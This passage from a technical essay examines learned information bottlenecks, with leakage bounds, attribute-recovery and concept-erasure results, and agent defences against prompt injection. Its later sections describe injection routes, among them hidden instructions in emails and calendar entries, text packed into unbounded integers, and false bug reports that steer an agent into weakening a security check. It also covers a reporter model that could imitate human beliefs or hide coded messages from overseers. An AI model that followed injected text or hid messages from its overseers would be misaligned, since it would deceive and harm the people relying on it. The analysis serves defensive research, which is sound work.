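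Limiting pointwise maximal leakage can require much less noise than local differential privacy. Suppose we add Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, to a yes-or-no variable coded as −1 or 1. For a limit of ln 1.5 nats, or 0.58 bits, local differential privacy needs a noise scale of 4.9. If we know that both values are equally common, pointwise maximal leakage needs a scale of only 1.8 for the same limit. But if one value has a probability of 10%, the scale rises to 4.3 and most of the advantage disappears.

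When Grosse and colleagues applied the method to income and sex in Adult, a standard census dataset, the noisy data kept considerably more information about the originals than under local differential privacy with the same parameter. The gain grew with the number of samples. However, the new guarantee, unlike that of local differential privacy, can fail if the estimate is bad.

The method has two serious limitations for learned bottlenecks. The number of samples it needs grows with N, which is 2^784 even for a black-and-white picture of 784 pixels. The method also covers estimation errors but not a large change in the inputs. When the door camera moved to the lobby, its distribution shifted by a distance of 1.44. Each kind of visitor made up only 1% of the training frames, so the theorem would have covered a shift of less than 0.02.

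### Limits add up over repeated use

A limit of 1 bit per call allows up to 1,000 bits over 1,000 calls. A compromised encoder with access to a 128-bit key can send the whole key in 128 calls without exceeding its limit. At one frame per second, the camera's cap of 2 bits per frame allows up to 21.6 kilobytes a day.

The exact statement is the chain rule for mutual information. Let S be a secret that influences every call, and Z_t the output of call t. Then

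```
I(S; Z_1, ..., Z_T)  =  Σ_t  I(S; Z_t | Z_1, ..., Z_{t−1})
```

so each call counts by what it adds to the earlier outputs. If every call uses fresh, independent noise and has a capacity of at most C bits, the total is at most T·C. Whatever an attacker has already learned about the secret only changes the distribution of possible inputs, and the capacity limit covers all of them.

The total can be much smaller than the sum of the separate limits. If someone encodes the same input 1,000 times with fresh noise, averaging the outputs is equivalent to a single output with a thousandth of the noise variance. For one coordinate with A = 1, the bound is then 5 bits, whereas the separate limits add up to 500. An attacker gets closer to the full sum by asking about something new each time.

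A limit that holds only for P can fail badly when the attacker adapts. Suppose the secret is 100 random bits and the first answer reveals the first 20. The attacker then asks a question that works like the triggered encoder, with those 20 bits as the trigger. The answer would carry almost no information under the original distribution, but the trigger is now certain to match, so the two answers together reveal all 100 bits.

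Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) prevent this in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*. Their system answers questions with a classifier trained on a secret dataset, which is one of 128 candidates. After each answer, the system updates the probability that an ideal adversary would assign to each candidate, and it uses the updated probabilities to set the noise for the next answer. They prove that the budgets then add up even if the attacker adapts, as long as the attacker learns about the secret only through the answers.

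The accumulated total still severely restricts the system. The table gives the budget per answer, in nats. The other columns show the theorem's upper bound on how often an attacker can correctly tell whether a given example was in the training data. Random guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Budget per answer | After 1 answer | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−4 | 67.5% | 100% | 100% |
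| 2^−20 | 50.07% | 56.89% | 100% |
| 2^−32 | 50.00% | 50.11% | 51.08% |

At the strictest of these budgets, the system labelled 87.79% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. This is possible because models trained on the candidates usually agree, and an answer they all share needs almost no noise. But the method requires a list of possible secrets short enough to update after every answer, and Zhu and colleagues leave larger cases to future work. A bottleneck that reads arbitrary images or text has no such list, so a capacity limit on each call is more practical.

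Researchers don't entirely agree on when limits add. Xiao and Devadas write that the mutual information between a secret and several outputs together can exceed the sum of the individual amounts, even if each mechanism has independent noise. This looks like a mistake for queries fixed in advance, because such outputs are independent of one another once the secret is known, so their joint information is at most the sum. The joint information can exceed the sum when outputs share noise. For example, if one output is a random bit and the next is that bit added to a secret bit (with 1 + 1 counted as 0), neither output alone carries information about the secret, but together they reveal it.

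The same addition applies within a single answer. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026), a database system that uses PAC Privacy, gives each released number a budget of B and bounds the information in an answer with c numbers by c·B. A table of 50 averages therefore uses as much of the budget as 50 separate questions.

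## Can a learned bottleneck serve as a safety boundary?

A safety boundary is a component whose limit the rest of a system relies on even when an attacker chooses the inputs. For example, a designer might let an agent (a language model that can take actions) read strangers' emails only through an encoder, and drop other precautions because so little information gets through. This is safe only if the encoder limits both how many bits pass and which ones, and if no message it can send would lead the agent to do harm.

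A hard cap or a rejection rule can guarantee a limit on the number of bits that pass through the bottleneck, but a training penalty can't. It is harder to control which bits pass and what the receiver does with them.

### Sending the task and nothing else

Security engineers try to give each program only the privileges it needs. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) asked whether a representation can be limited in the same way, so that it is useful for one task and reveals nothing else. They found this is usually impossible, even when deployment inputs come from the training distribution.

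Suppose a user sends a representation Z to a company that should predict a label Y, such as whether a face is smiling. The company has to learn Y, and with it anything that Y implies. In the face dataset that the researchers used, the label "attractive" correlates with gender, so even a perfect encoder that sends only this label helps someone guess gender. They call this fundamental leakage and don't count it against the encoder. What they count is

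```
leakage    = max over attributes S of
             log2 [ chance of guessing S from Z and Y
                    / chance of guessing S from Y alone ]

usefulness = log2 [ chance of guessing Y from Z
                    / chance of guessing Y without Z ]
```

By the theorem, leakage is at least as large as usefulness if every input could have any label, however unlikely. Under this assumption, knowing Y rules out no input, so it doesn't reduce the worst-case leakage. If we ignore what Y reveals, the inequality follows immediately, because leakage is a maximum over attributes and Y is one of them. The result also holds if we measure usefulness by mutual information.

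For example, suppose an encoder sends one bit for each of 2,000 photographs, half of them labelled "smiling", and the bit matches the label 90% of the time. The bit raises the chance of guessing the label from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. Someone who knows that a photograph is labelled "smiling" has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which one it is. The bit divides those 1,000 photographs into groups of 900 and 100, which doubles the average chance to 2 in 1,000, a larger gain than the factor of 1.8 on the task.

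But a chance of 2 in 1,000 is still tiny. The theorem guarantees only a relative gain on some attribute, which may be obscure or harmless. It rules out a promise to reveal "nothing else", but it doesn't show that an encoder must reveal race or health. It also assumes that the input doesn't determine the label exactly. When it does, an encoder that sends only the label leaks nothing beyond it. Stadler and colleagues argue that many real labels, such as emotions, are too uncertain for this exception to apply.

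They also conclude that least-privilege learning can't preserve more usefulness than local differential privacy, the strictest measure in the previous section. This conclusion seems too strong, because their proof only shows that the same upper bound on usefulness applies to both. A noiseless encoder with two outputs has a leakage of at most 1 bit and can predict a balanced yes-or-no label with 99% accuracy if the label is that predictable. Local differential privacy with a limit of 1 bit allows at most 67% accuracy.

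In their main experiment, the researchers trained each network to predict one of 12 facial attributes. An adversary with about 2,600 labelled photographs then tried to infer the other attributes from the network's last layer. For every task, there was at least one attribute on which the adversary gained more than the network gained on its own task. The researchers then trained each network to hide the attribute it leaked most. This worked for that attribute, but the adversary's gain on another one always exceeded the network's gain on its own task, which the researchers call a "whack-a-mole" effect. These networks had no information penalty, so the experiment isn't a direct test of bottlenecks, although the theorem covers any encoder.

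### Recovering attributes that training was meant to hide

A designer may settle for hiding one known attribute. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) tests two ways of doing this. In adversarial training, the encoder learns to defeat a second network that tries to infer the attribute. The other method adds a term to the VIB objective that penalizes information about the attribute. The table shows the percentage of cases in which an attacker correctly inferred the attribute from the representation.

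| Task | Hidden attribute | Guessing | No protection | Adversarial training | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Gender | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |

The information penalty almost completely hid the type of scene, while task accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. It was much less effective at hiding identity, which the attacker still inferred at more than seven times the rate expected from guessing. Stronger penalties mostly hurt task performance, and in some cases the network stopped learning the task altogether.

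A better attack trained a separate network to recognise the attribute, then learned a transformation that made the protected representations resemble that network's features. This raised the success rate for identity from 10.6% to 16.4% under the information penalty, and for race from 53.3% to 59.4% under adversarial training. No transformation of z can add information about the input, so z already contained the extra information that the simpler attack missed.

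The most relevant result for distribution shift came from gender classifiers trained on faces of only one race. Song and Shmatikov applied them to faces of four races and inferred race from the encoders' outputs with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost as well as from a classifier trained on all four. The encoders passed on information about race even though race never varied in the training data. For the same reason, a penalty on that information could not have had any effect during training.

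Research on concept erasure, which removes an attribute from representations after training, has a similar problem with weak attackers. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that earlier methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers. Its method repeatedly reshapes the representation to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that also detects nonlinear patterns. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai and Ravfogel, 2026), linear methods have guarantees only against linear classifiers, while existing nonlinear methods erase more in practice but have no formal guarantees.

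Perfect erasure is possible for some kinds of data, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives functions that achieve it. But erasure that is perfect on one distribution can fail on another. Suppose an encoder takes a sensitive bit and a second bit, and outputs only whether they match. If the second bit is a fair coin flip in training, the output reveals nothing about the sensitive bit. If an attacker always sets the second bit to 1, the output reveals the sensitive bit every time. The encoder sends one bit in both cases, so checking its output against a bit limit would not detect the change.

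Hiding an attribute can also make the representation less robust. In *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024) trained encoders on celebrity photographs to hide gender, keep other information and resist small changes to the image. An attacker inferred gender 81% of the time when training put no weight on privacy, and 57% of the time at the strongest privacy setting. But accuracy at detecting gray hair fell from 91% to 81%, and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 87% to 71%.

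Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the task is related to the hidden attribute. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another have the positive label. If the representation perfectly hides the group, any classifier that uses it gives positive answers equally often in both groups, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points.

### One bit under the sender's control

Suppose an agent sees only "urgent" or "not urgent" for each email. A trained encoder reads the email and chooses the label, and trusted code blocks any other output. The agent therefore receives at most 1 bit per email, whoever wrote it. But a sender who learns what the encoder looks for can choose which label the agent sees.

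A dishonest sender can waste the user's time if "urgent" moves the email to the top of the inbox, but can cost the user a lot of money if the same bit makes the agent pay an invoice without the usual check. Both systems have the same encoder and the same cap, so the difference in their safety comes entirely from what the bit triggers.

A small cap does make the receiver easier to check. One email can produce only two messages, so a designer can work out what happens after each. Ten emails can produce 1,024 sequences, still few enough for a program to test. The 32 codes of 10 bits from the previous section allow 2^320 possible messages, far too many to test. Checking is also easier if simple code handles the message instead of a language model, because a language model's response may vary between runs and depends on everything else in its context.

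### Restricting an agent to fixed data types

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent reads. Researchers have built agents that work somewhat like the email example to prevent this. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) traces the problem to agents not separating instructions from data. A compressor that passes on words, as IBProtector does, can therefore also pass on an instruction.

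*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a defence that uses two language models. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't take actions. A privileged model takes actions but can refer to the quarantined model's results only by name, without reading them. An attacker's text can still end up in an email that the agent sends, but it can't determine which actions the agent takes. But the design doesn't work when the right action depends on the content of the untrusted text.

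Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model send the privileged one a little information. It can send whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. They built three agents this way:

- A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. It uses the median of each.
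- A scheduling agent receives a list of time slots that the other person has suggested by email.
- A bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug and a list of suspicious places in the code, given as file numbers and line numbers. A planner that hasn't seen the bug report then writes three repair plans. A model that has seen the report picks one, but can return only its number.

The table shows how often each agent completed its task without an attack, and how often an attack succeeded.

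| Agent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce performance in shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers or time slots contain nearly everything the agent needs. In bug fixing, the agent succeeded about a third less often. The researchers think this is because the ordinary-language explanations in bug reports often matter for the repair.

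The argument for safety rests on the claim that numbers and fixed choices can't express an instruction, not on the tests, which each used one fixed attack text. The claim is mostly convincing, although a number without an upper limit can encode any text. A whole number of about 240 digits can hold a 100-character message, and a language model might decode it. The researchers keep lists short to prevent such attacks. A designer who wants a hard cap should also give every number a range. The two review scores, for instance, carry less than 7 bits between them.

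Misinformation is a bigger problem, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent it. An attacker could write a bug report that directs the agent to a correct security check and classifies it as faulty. Every field would be valid, and the agent might weaken the check while trying to fix it. The shopping agent is partly protected because one dishonest review among many barely changes a median, but someone who writes most of the reviews can control the median.

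The scheduling agent can also reveal information by doing its job. Someone who proposes many different meeting times can learn when the user is busy. The test wouldn't count this as an attack because it checked only for a secret phrase from the event descriptions.

Free text may also reach the privileged model through the user's calendar. The scheduling agent copies the meeting's description there without reading it, but the privileged model reads the calendar when it schedules the next meeting and could then encounter an instruction hidden in the description. The tests simulated separate email threads, so they wouldn't have revealed this. The restriction has to cover every place where the privileged model might later read the attacker's text.

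### Compression as a way to get honest answers

Some proposals for making AI systems honest also rely on limiting what a component can see. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. One network, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

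The reporter might learn to translate the information in the predictor's internal state, or it might learn to give the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Both strategies can score equally well in training. Their answers can differ if a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, because the predictor's internal state may encode the theft while a person watching the video would not know about it.

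The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version should contain enough information to answer many questions, but too little for another network to reconstruct the video. The hope is that the reporter could then no longer infer what someone watching the video would believe, so answering honestly would be its best strategy.

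The objection is that the compressor could work out what the viewer believes and send that. This would satisfy the requirement, since those beliefs are enough to answer the questions and reveal nothing else about the video. It might even take fewer bits than an accurate summary, because it leaves out everything a person wouldn't understand. "The diamond is there" takes one bit whether it is true or only what a viewer would think.

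The center has doubts about its own objection, because the simplest version of such a compressor would have to consider every possible state of the world, which may take too much computation. It also writes that compression seems to make a dishonest reporter's job harder, and it expects the best compressor in practice to mix honest translation with imitation of human beliefs. The proposal received a prize, but nobody has shown that it produces honest answers.

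A related proposal rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI. The reporter could then hide messages in its choice of words. Restricting it to a few fixed answers would prevent that and limit how much the two systems can exchange. But on questions people can't check, such as ones about the dark side of the moon, the reporter could still answer arbitrarily and use those answers as a code with other meanings.

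### Where a learned bottleneck is enough

The case for learned bottlenecks is much stronger when the inputs come from a stable source and nobody is trying to manipulate them. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, trained an encoder on census records to hide each person's gender. Their decoder receives the gender separately, so the encoder doesn't need to include it in the representation. An attacker using the representation inferred gender correctly 60% to 64% of the time, less than the 67% it would get by always guessing the more common one. With two earlier methods, the attacker was correct 79% to 95% of the time.

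A trained mechanism can also come close to the best possible one for a known distribution. In *Optimal Obfuscation Mechanisms via Machine Learning*, Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) trained one network to blur people's locations while another tried to identify the people. On real data, when a lot of blurring was allowed, even the strongest possible attacker named the wrong person 80% of the time, compared with 83% for the optimal mechanism and 33% for a standard method that adds random noise. They point out that the standard method aims at a stronger guarantee for each person, while theirs measures average privacy. Average privacy may be a reasonable choice for a service whose users' movements change little from month to month.

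A bottleneck can also be one layer of defence among several. IBProtector let through about half of the adaptive jailbreaks, which is far too many for a safety boundary, but it makes an attacker work harder. If a second defence lets through 10% of attacks and the two fail independently, about 5% would get past both. But an attacker will look for inputs that defeat both, so the true rate could be closer to 10%.

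The most promising design combines a trained encoder with a hard cap on how much information it can send. Training determines what the encoder keeps from ordinary inputs, and the cap limits the damage from unusual ones. The receiver still has to treat every message as if an attacker may have chosen it.

### What a claim of limited information should report

Someone who claims that a component passes little information should report at least the following:

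- The distribution of inputs behind the measurement, including where and when they came from, whether the encoder trained on them, and who could influence them.
- The average of R(x) and its tail, such as the 99.9th percentile and the maximum, with the number of inputs tested. If none of 100,000 independent inputs has a rate above 10 bits, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.003% of inputs from that distribution do. This doesn't apply to inputs an attacker chooses.
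- Any hard cap, in bits, and the part of the system that enforces it. If the cap depends on noise, the report should say who sets the noise and whether it stays on in use.
- Adaptive tests, with the attacker's access, goal and search effort. Raising the rate, recovering a hidden attribute and choosing the output are separate goals that need separate tests. For hidden attributes, the attacker should be at least as strong as the one used in training.
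- The number of uses, the resulting total in bits, and whether one person can send many inputs or read many outputs.

For the door camera, such a report might state that the rate averaged 0.24 bits per frame, with a maximum of 6.6, over 100,000 frames recorded at one doorway in spring. Trusted code allows only four symbols, so no frame can carry more than 2 bits, which limits the camera to 21.6 kilobytes a day at one frame per second. In adaptive tests, people in brown uniforms could make the camera send "courier" at will, so that symbol must never unlock the door.
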